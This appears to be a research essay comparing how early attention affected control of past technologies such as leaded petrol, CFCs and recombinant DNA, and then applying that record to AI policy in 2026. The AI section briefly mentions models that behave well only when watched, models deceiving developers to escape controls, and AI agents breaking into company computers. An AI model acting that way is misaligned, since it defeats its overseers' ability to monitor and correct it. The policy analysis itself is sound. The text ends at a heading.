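Among the remembered cases, 8 of the 16 technologies with early attention turned out well, compared with 2 of the 10 without it. Early attention seems to raise the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent, although the true rate is 80 per cent either way. The likelihood ratio is (8 ÷ 10) ÷ (8 ÷ 16) = 1.6, although the true ratio is 1. Biased memory alone could therefore produce a ratio close to the top of the range found in the eight real cases.

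Other collections of cases are biased in other ways. Pessimists Archive gathers newspaper clippings of alarm about inventions that proved beneficial, such as bicycles, lifts and radio, which makes early alarm seem nearly always silly. The European Environment Agency's histories mostly concern correct warnings that nobody acted on, so someone who read only those would conclude that early alarm is nearly always right but almost never has any effect. The agency did look for unnecessary precautions to include in its first volume, but found no case strong enough, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

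Two books comparing American and European regulation reached different conclusions, largely because of how they chose their cases. The political scientist David Vogel examined prominent cases and concluded that Europe had replaced the United States as the more cautious regulator around 1990. A rival team picked 100 risks at random from a long list and found no large shift. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), who worked on the rival book, report in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that the two sides were equally cautious throughout for a third of the risks, and that only 5 per cent followed Vogel's pattern of a complete reversal. Europe did become more cautious about modified crops, but the United States became more cautious about tobacco and fine particles in the air. Generalising from the dispute over crops would therefore have given the wrong answer for most risks.

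### A better dataset

The random sample behind that result is a useful model for studying early attention. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) collected 11,992 entries from 403 published lists of risks. They removed entries about other regions and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks, then drew 100 at random. Two researchers separately judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004, recorded how confident they were, and settled disagreements by discussion.

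Their data cannot show whether early attention predicts successful control, because they did not record when people first became aware of each risk or when it caused harm. They also gave every risk equal weight, so a trivial hazard counted as much as a potential catastrophe. Most of their lists came from research on what people worry about, so dangers that nobody had noticed are probably missing.

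In 2023, *marcel2's quick takes* on the EA Forum called for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would lead to catastrophe. It would record, for example, whether "multiple people working on the tech believed it was dangerous" and whether the claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. These details could separate informed warnings from mere dislike of new things. But because the dataset would include only technologies that somebody feared, it could show which kinds of fear tend to come true, but not whether feared technologies turn out better than those that nobody worried about.

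marcel2 thought the project was worth up to $20,000 and wanted it done within about two months. Hammitt and colleagues needed about a year to build their list, with one full-time researcher and six part-time assistants, and another year for two full-time researchers to classify the risks and score the sample. A quick spreadsheet might still be enough to answer people who say that every past alarm was false, since that takes only a few solid counterexamples. It would not be enough to estimate a likelihood ratio.

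A better study would choose technologies at random from a list compiled without hazards in mind, such as the product categories in an old industrial census, rather than start from what people feared. One team would date the warnings, controversies and rules without knowing how each technology turned out, and another would judge the outcomes without seeing those dates. This would keep researchers from searching harder for early warnings when they know a disaster followed.

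The researchers should also publish their scoring rules before they begin. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an early version of Hansen and Tickner's count labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real", even where no harm had occurred. Agreeing in advance on what counts as a real risk would stop anyone from choosing a definition to get the result they want, though it would not end such disputes.

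The sample would have to be much larger than eight. Suppose early attention appears in 60 per cent of good outcomes and 40 per cent of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Researchers would need about 100 technologies that turned out well and 100 that turned out badly to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If only one technology in five turns out badly, a random sample would have to include about 500. Researchers could save work by deliberately including extra failures, provided they chose those failures at random instead of taking the famous ones.

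## What else could explain the outcomes

The outcomes of the eight scored technologies varied widely, and how early people worried about them explains almost none of the variation. Five other explanations are worth testing against the same cases. Some may be confounders, which are factors that influence both attention and outcome. A confounder can make the two look linked when they aren't, or hide a real link.

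### Hazards that were small anyway

For two of the three technologies with good outcomes, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, the main hazards people feared were probably tiny or absent. The two with bad outcomes, leaded petrol and asbestos, did enormous damage.

This explanation is partly true by definition, because a harmless technology scores well whatever anyone does about it. It also can't explain CFCs, which were dangerous and are the clearest success of the eight. But it suggests that what specialists already know about a technology's dangers is better evidence than a count of years. In 1922 doctors already knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body, whereas in 1975 two scientists at Asilomar had data suggesting that the standard laboratory bacterium was feeble. A forecaster who knew both facts would have worried more about leaded petrol than about recombinant DNA.

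### Montreal and Kyoto

The second explanation is that control succeeds when substitutes make it cheap and the leading countries gain from it even if no others join. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) tested this by comparing the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Under Kyoto, rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and developing countries promised no cuts.

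Ozone depletion and climate change are both caused by long-lasting gases that come from many countries and harm everyone, and the United States was a leading source of these gases in both cases. People began to recognise climate change as a serious problem in the 1950s, two decades before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging the ozone layer. If a longer warning helped, the Kyoto Protocol should have had the better chance of success. But the US Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone in 1987, and ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

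Sunstein attributes the difference to what American officials thought each treaty would cost and achieve. The table gives the estimates he reports, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal's limits, US alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
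| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | 4 cents |
| Kyoto's limits, US alone | 0 | 325 | Nothing |

Most of the benefit of the Montreal Protocol was avoided illness. The EPA projected more than five million extra American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. President Reagan's officials disagreed about the treaty until his economic advisers found that the lives saved were worth far more than the controls would cost.

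For the world as a whole, Montreal had an estimated net benefit of about $900 billion, while Kyoto had an estimated net loss of between $119 billion and $242 billion. Kyoto did so badly partly because it would have reduced warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, according to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose estimates Sunstein uses.

Part of the gap comes from how the benefits were calculated. The ozone figures include deaths more than 150 years ahead and use a low discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A lower rate would have made Kyoto look much better. Sunstein doesn't endorse either set of figures. His argument requires only that officials believed something like them, and he warns that two treaties are "only two data points". Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate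 change and how much more a country must do about it. That is a fair correction, but those differences are also a large part of why Kyoto seemed so expensive.

The comparison between ozone and climate policy counts against the idea that some countries are simply more cautious than others. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan 2008) notes that Britain was slow to support limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but later supported limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Britain exported a lot of CFCs, and by 1997 its greenhouse gas emissions were already 5 per cent below their 1990 level, so in each case it preferred the policy that was cheap for it.

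Costs can also change. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in the early 2020s, and argues that new technology made possible climate policies that voters would once have rejected.

Leaded petrol is harder to explain this way. A country that removes lead from its petrol cleans its own air whatever its neighbours do, so the gain from acting alone was more direct than with CFCs, and substitutes existed. But in 1925 the companies denied that they had any alternative, and nobody had estimated what lead was doing to children, so the gain from removing it didn't persuade governments to act.

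### Few producers and things to inspect

Governments can enforce rules on a dangerous technology more easily when only a few firms make it and inspectors can find it. Vermeer compared four technologies on these and related factors in the study for the research organisation RAND that also covered the spread of nuclear weapons.

| | Serious safety or security risk | Both military and civilian uses | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical things to control |
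|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the time of the Asilomar conference, and those for the internet describe its beginnings, when nobody saw an obvious danger to life.

Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, shows what can happen when there is nothing to inspect. Public-key cryptography was invented in the 1970s and made strong encryption practical for ordinary businesses. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, saw the threat to its work almost at once. It tried to stop the government from funding the research and warned that a conference on the subject would break arms-export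 law. After a public dispute, it reached an agreement with academics on limited reviews.

For about two decades the government then restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Foreigners who were determined to get it did so anyway, American software firms lost sales, and weak versions designed for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023. A National Academies report concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government largely gave up the controls a few years later. Officials had acted long before encryption was widely used, so this is another case in which early attention failed.

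Physical control doesn't fully explain the outcomes even in Vermeer's own cases. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos that would become children, much as Berg's group had done for recombinant DNA in 1974. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Embryo editing requires physical materials and facilities, just as recombinant DNA work does. Vermeer attributes the different result to a lack of agreement, because the 1975 discussion was about a narrow technical danger and involved a fairly small group, while the later one involved ethics, more money and many more people.

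Among the scored cases, having few producers helps to explain why CFCs and reactors were controlled, and having one main funder had much the same effect for recombinant DNA. This explanation fails badly for leaded petrol. In the 1920s one company sold the additive and a handful of plants made it, so inspection would have been very easy. Concentration makes a rule easier to enforce once it exists, but it also lets the industry oppose the rule with a single, well-funded voice. Vermeer counts a governance failure only when someone breaches existing controls, so leaded petrol would not count as one, because there were hardly any controls to breach.

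### Harm that people can see

Governments tend to act faster on an injury that stands out. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) describes three hazards that regulators dealt with promptly once people had been hurt: the hormone DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride, and the pesticide DBCP. In each instance, four to seven cases were enough, because the cancers were very rare or, with DBCP, because the men's sperm counts had dropped. Someone will investigate five cases of a cancer that doctors almost never see, but no family doctor would notice a loss of two or three IQ points in every child in the country, even though the total harm is far larger.

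The ozone hole was just as conspicuous. Sunstein thinks its vividness mattered to the negotiations, as did the image of a protective shield wearing away and the thought of skin cancer among sunbathers. Leaded petrol produced no comparably visible sign of harm, because everybody carried some lead and researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers studying social media have a similar problem today.

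Visible harm explains the asbestos case less well. Britain adopted rules within three years of ordering a proper survey, but they covered only the factory workers whose lung scarring officials had measured. The visible harm to these workers helped get them protected, but it may also have reassured officials about everyone else.

### Worrying about the right thing

Several technologies may have been poorly controlled because early debate focused on the wrong hazard. Congress worried about online pornography before anyone argued about endless social media feeds. In 1924, newspapers wrote more about factory workers poisoned while making leaded gasoline than about exhaust fumes. Critics of genetically modified crops focused on food safety, but the clearest damage came from herbicide-resistant weeds.

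Hamilton and Henderson correctly warned the 1925 conference about slow lead poisoning in the streets, but they lost the argument. Nuclear engineers had worried mainly about the wrong kind of accident before Three Mile Island, yet the containment building held. A precaution that works against many kinds of accident can make up for a wrong guess about which one will happen.

### How well the explanations fit

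| Explanation | Cases it helps to explain | Cases it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was small | Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, food from modified crops | CFCs |
| Substitutes existed and acting alone paid | CFCs | Early leaded petrol |
| Few producers, or things to inspect | CFCs, nuclear power, recombinant DNA | Leaded petrol |
| Harm was visible | CFCs, leaded petrol (invisible for decades) | Asbestos |
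| Attention was on the right hazard | CFCs, social media, resistant weeds | The experts on lead, nanotechnology |

The hazard from CFCs was not small, but they had every other advantage, so we can't tell from this case which of those advantages mattered most. Two explanations combined fit the outcomes better than any single one. In the five cases with a clearly good or bad verdict, the outcome was good if the hazard was small or a major producer expected to profit from a replacement, and bad otherwise.

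That rule deserves some suspicion, because it was put together with the outcomes in full view. Suppose someone labels three good cases and two bad ones "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The chance of labelling all the good ones "yes" and all the bad ones "no" is:

(½)⁵ = 1 in 32

If five unrelated explanations each have a 1 in 32 chance of fitting perfectly by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (31/32)⁵, or about 15 per cent. With ten explanations it is 27 per cent, and allowing combinations raises it further. Thalidomide in the United States is already an exception to the rule, because the hazard was severe and Merrell had no replacement to sell, yet a law requiring every drug company to show that a drug was safe before selling it kept most of the harm out of the country.

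### When alarm marks a hard problem

Early attention might look useless partly because people worry more about dangerous technologies. If people are most alarmed about the hardest problems, early alarm will often come before failure even when it helps. The invented figures below describe 100 technologies, half of them hard to control. In this example, early alarm raises the success rate by ten percentage points for both hard and easy problems.

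| | Early alarm | No early alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems controlled | 16 of 40 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Easy problems controlled | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All problems controlled | 25 of 50 (50%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Overall, alarm seems to lower the chance of success from 70 to 50 per cent, because 40 of the 50 technologies that caused alarm were hard to control. Difficulty is a confounder because it both causes alarm and makes failure more likely.

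Early alarm helps in both rows of the table, so a campaigner deciding whether to raise the alarm should go ahead. But a forecaster who can't tell hard problems from easy ones should treat early alarm in the table as a sign that control is less likely to succeed.

Some technologies drew attention because they were dangerous. Leaded petrol reached the front pages because it had killed people, and nuclear power frightened experts because they knew what radiation does. But recombinant DNA and self-copying machines also caused alarm, though their hazards were probably tiny, and Mazur found that heavily publicised warnings were no more likely to be true than others. The link between danger and attention is therefore too unreliable to fully explain why early debate and regulation show no consistent relationship with successful control.

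### When success leaves no evidence

Public concern about acid rain faded in large part because power stations cut their sulphur emissions. In *The Citizen's Guide to Climate Success*, Mark Jaccard (2020) describes the usual sequence, in which scientists warn, industry objects, standards force a change in technology and the threat shrinks. He writes that "afterwards, almost no one can say what technologies and what policies were involved."

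A disaster that somebody prevented looks much like one that was never going to happen, which biases any count of cases against early attention. This resemblance can also weaken support for a rule while the danger is still real. In 1982, when estimates of ozone loss were falling, members of the American delegation to the ozone talks said they would not have banned CFC spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The ban was one of the best decisions in the record, and the first published report of the ozone hole appeared three years after they said this.

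Researchers can get around this problem by looking at what happened after a rule was relaxed, as NIH did with recombinant DNA, or in a place that never had the rule, as with thalidomide in West Germany. For CFCs, they can use known chemistry to calculate the damage that would have occurred without regulation. None of these checks is possible for nanotechnology, so a success or a lucky escape is most likely to have gone unnoticed there.

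### When attention fades

The political scientist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described a pattern that he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. A problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
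4. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though agencies and programmes set up earlier may still be working on it.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it hurt a minority, arose from something that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was no longer exciting. Leaded petrol, as people understood it in 1926, met all three conditions. The known victims were a few dozen workers, drivers wanted smoother engines, and the deaths had stopped. The rules were incomplete when interest faded, and they stayed that way. If attention usually fades within a few years, a long lead time is less useful than it seems, because most of it will pass before the public takes notice or after it loses interest.

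*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government activity follows the cycle, using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity rose and fell, peaking during or just after the period of greatest public concern, but it didn't fall back to its starting level. In the five policy areas Peters and Hogwood could test, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before.

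This gives some support to the idea that a burst of attention leaves useful institutions behind, though an office can exist without achieving anything. The five areas included defence and education but not the environment, where activity peaked in the 1970s, too late for the data to show what followed. Opinion polls fill a little of that gap. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of them and found that the public had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment.

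### CFCs and leaded petrol

CFCs and leaded petrol are useful to compare because they had much in common. Both came out of General Motors research in which Thomas Midgley took part, and DuPont made both. Each did its job well and cheaply while causing slow damage that users couldn't see. Manufacturers of both said the danger was unproven, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". The warning about lead came about thirteen years before leaded petrol was widely used, while the warning about CFCs came about six years after they were in wide use. On timing alone, leaded petrol should have been controlled more successfully.

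Leaded petrol and CFCs differed in who did the research. According to the European Environment Agency, the leaded petrol industry held a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s. CFC makers also paid for studies and publicised them aggressively, but universities, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA were studying the same question, so no company could control what the government learned.

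Companies and consumers could also give up CFC aerosols more easily than leaded gasoline. A deodorant maker could change its propellant and stay in business, as Johnson & Johnson did in 1977, and American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. A pedestrian in 1925 could not avoid breathing exhaust. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, belonged to a car maker and an oil company, so two of the firms best placed to abandon the additive were earning money from it.

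Replacing CFCs also became attractive to DuPont, their largest producer. By 1986 it had made progress on substitutes and supported an international freeze. Sunstein says DuPont's motives remain unclear, but thinks it probably saw a market in which it would have an advantage over foreign rivals. Ethyl could not expect a similar advantage from alcohol blends, which two dozen countries were already using.

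The biggest difference between the two cases may be that the warnings came half a century apart. In 1925 no federal agency was responsible for clean air, and the Public Health Service relied on the industry's goodwill. The EPA opened in 1970, proposed limits on lead in 1972, and helped ban CFC spray cans in 1978. The new agency therefore acted on both chemicals within six years, nearly fifty years after the warning about lead and four years after the one about CFCs. By then car makers also needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, so a powerful industry wanted the lead gone.

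That change within the history of leaded petrol is better evidence than the contrast between the two chemicals. The additive was as poisonous in 1925 as in 1975, and people had mostly forgotten the early alarm. But the law, the independent science and the interests of car makers had all changed. They changed at about the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

### What timing adds

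Knowing when people first raised the alarm about a technology seems to do little to help predict whether it will be controlled, if we already know how dangerous it is, who could profit from replacing it, and whether anyone independent is measuring the harm. But eight cases are too few to show that it doesn't help at all.

The best argument that early attention matters is that it can create these other advantages. If alarm leads to substitutes, and substitutes lead to control, then comparing only technologies with equally good substitutes will hide the alarm's effect. The substitutes would be a mediator, which is a step between cause and effect, and adjusting for a mediator as if it were a confounder is a mistake.

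CFCs provide good evidence for this. The spray-can ban gave American producers a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty. European producers, whose governments had mostly settled for voluntary codes, tried to protect their existing sales. In 1987 DuPont accepted international limits, while Britain still opposed strict ones out of concern for its own producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The chemical and the science were the same in America and Europe, though American voters had been more worried from the start. The early alarm also led Congress, in 1977, to give the EPA power to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public, and the agency kept that power after public interest faded.

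Early attention to a technology doesn't automatically produce independent research or an agency with a duty to look again. The European Environment Agency found that over about two decades the European Union had budgeted €28.5 billion for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology, and had spent only about 3 per cent of it on possible hazards, although all three had drawn plenty of early worry. The alarm over leaded petrol left behind neither a research programme nor such an agency. In 1926, asking who would measure the lead in city air over the next ten years would have been more useful than asking when the worry had begun. The timing gave grounds for hope, but the government had no plans to measure the lead.

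## What the record says about AI

Scoring AI by the same rules requires choosing a hazard first, because people worry about AI for many reasons, from lost jobs to faked videos. The largest feared harms are people using AI to kill on an enormous scale and AI systems escaping human control. The dates below refer to these harms because failing to prevent them would matter most, and because Barnett's argument was partly about harms of this size.

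### Five dates for AI

The first qualified warning arguably dates from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in *Science* that people should be very sure what purpose they give a machine if they cannot interfere once it has started. But readers could do little about this, because nobody knew how to build such a machine. A more cautious date is 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities described specific ways in which learning systems could cause accidents. One of these researchers, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic and looks back on his early safety work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

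AI has been the subject of sustained public controversy since 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous autumn, and it gained 100 million users within months (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Open letters and congressional hearings followed.

More than a billion people now use AI. Wide use began in about 2024 if occasional use counts, and perhaps in 2026 if it does not. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that this use took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

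The European Union set the first binding rules on these hazards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026.

| | AI, for mass-casualty misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|
| First qualified warning | 2016 (arguably 1960) |
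| Sustained public controversy | 2023 |
| First binding rule | August 2025 in the EU, enforceable from August 2026; January 2026 in California |
| Wide use | About 2024 |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | None |
| Hazard outcome | Unknown |
| Benefit outcome | Mostly kept so far |
| Attribution | Too early to judge |

If wide use of AI began in 2024, public debate started at roughly the same time and regulation started later. The expert warning came eight years before wide use, the public controversy one year before it, and the first binding rule one year after it. In the five earlier cases where controversy came before wide use, it came at least four years before. If wide use instead began in 2026, the controversy came three years before it and the rule one year before it, both still shorter leads than for recombinant DNA.

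This measure may make AI look harder to control than it is. Utilities that ordered large reactors in 1967 had to keep the design for decades, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and the systems people fear most do not exist yet, so a government could still change their design. But the companies, investors and customers who would resist a change already exist, and Collingridge worried about them as well as about fixed designs.

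All the attention came before any large harm of the feared kinds, but nobody knows how long before. If a catastrophe happened in 2030, the controversy would have started seven years earlier and the first binding rule would have come five years earlier. Governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, the gap between the controversy and a catastrophe may be shorter than seven years.

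### What Americans told pollsters

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

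Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same month that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Willingness to give something up is a better test of how much people care. Eighty-six per cent said the government should make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

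Such opinions alone do not make a law likely. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. A politician therefore has little to gain yet from campaigning on AI safety. The polls also measure what people say when asked about AI, which is different from what they vote on.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

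The European Union has the strongest powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers show that legislators were serious, but they are only four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly officials will use them.

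The American federal government relies mostly on cooperation from AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks them to let the government assess their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes this as a sharp change of direction.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. National security officials design a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores high enough, the government asks its developer for early access, which the developer may refuse. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The White House finished the detailed framework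 in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September.

The order counts as attention without a binding rule under the definition used for the other technologies. It resembles the voluntary limit on leaded petrol that Ethyl accepted in 1926.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely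 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay matters much less than that. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its researchers kept working on how to build better models.

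Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to improve later ones, and Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The logic is that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so delaying each step slows the whole process. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

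Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same forecasting model for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.) They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers would carry on with the newest model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Dividing the delay by the wait gives:

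37 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.6 days gained per day of waiting

126 ÷ 60 = 2.1 days gained per day of waiting

Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. At 2.1 days gained per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days. The wait would probably be longer, since the gain per day seems to shrink as the wait grows.

All these numbers come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the second analysis does not independently confirm the first. Lifland's group also wants a much longer pause and has a reason to regard small ones as inadequate. But the two-to-three-day figure would have to be at least ten times too low for the training delay to give society even an extra month.

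Counting days also leaves out the delay's stated purpose, which is to make Anthropic's models harder to steal. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to do that, the added security may matter more than the delay itself. The older cases suggest judging a pause by what remains after it ends. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 led to enforceable conditions on funding, whereas Ethyl's pause in 1925 ended with no national regulation. So far, Anthropic's delay is closer to Ethyl's, because no American agency has the power to make Anthropic or its competitors keep to the higher standard.

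### Barnett's forecast, three years later

Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that American rules would require sensible checks for deception before 2035, such as a check on whether a model behaves well only because it is being watched. His first piece of evidence was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

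The federal order that partly fills the gap tests models for hacking ability, which does not reliably indicate whether they deceive their developers. The order would therefore not meet Barnett's condition even if it were mandatory.

California has come closest with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. Developers must also tell the state if a model deceives them to escape their controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. But the law does not specify any test for deception, so a developer with a vague plan may have to do much less testing than one with a careful plan. New York's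 governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

Congress may replace these state laws with something stronger or with very little. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). A bipartisan draft from June would suspend state laws for three years, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Senate negotiators then proposed a draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

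No American law yet requires the tests Barnett predicted, but his forecast has eight years left. He was right that concern would last and that governments would respond to more capable systems. Even the administration that revoked the 2023 order later wanted to see models before their release. The forecast could also come true quickly, since Amodei has proposed compulsory outside testing and risk assessments that cover alignment. A 60 per cent chance still looks reasonable, but 90 per cent looks too high because a change of president undid his main example so easily.

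### Substitutes, producers, chips and rivals

The factors that fitted the older cases better than timing are mixed for AI, and the least favorable is the lack of a substitute. DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell something else for the same jobs. Nobody has a safer product that can do everything a leading AI model does, and the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. A company that has spent heavily on safety might still profit from rules that force its rivals to do the same, but it would have a weaker commercial reason to support regulation than DuPont had, because it would have to slow down its own best product.

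The number of producers depends on which models one counts. Only a handful of companies make the most capable ones, but Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. They also point out that people can freely download many models that are one generation behind the best. Once a model is released this way, inspectors cannot get it back, and users can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. A government could therefore control each new capability for only a limited time, rarely more than 6 to 12 months going by Amodei's estimate of the gap with Chinese models.

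RAND's comparison of older technologies suggested that a technology is easier to control when it involves physical things that can be inspected, as AI does with its chips. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised processors, and Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply. The chips are AI's closest similarity to nuclear technology, but the similarity is incomplete. An inspector can tell whether a plant is enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the same chips, and often the same model, can help design a medicine or a poison. A government that counts chips can learn who is able to train a powerful model, but not whether the model is safe.

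Rivalry between states is the clearest bad sign for control of AI, as it was for the Baruch Plan. *Pacing the Frontier* says that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage, even though leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown.

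Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models and might steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. This is a good reason to think that a short American delay would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. The argument would not support a long delay, because a Chinese company that had caught up would have to do its own research anyway. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

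### Visible harm

AI has begun to cause visible incidents. The White House finished its testing framework weeks after AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into companies' computers (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", where the witnesses included the president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), the METR president's written evidence, discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

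This fits the pattern in which officials act faster on conspicuous injuries, but they may then make rules only for the harm they have seen, as British officials did when they protected asbestos factory workers but not builders. The federal tests cover hacking, while the larger fears include biological weapons and models that hide what they are doing. Deception is especially hard to regulate this way because a model that deceived people successfully would leave little to see. The public is also divided, with 52 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

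### Why the risk was low in July

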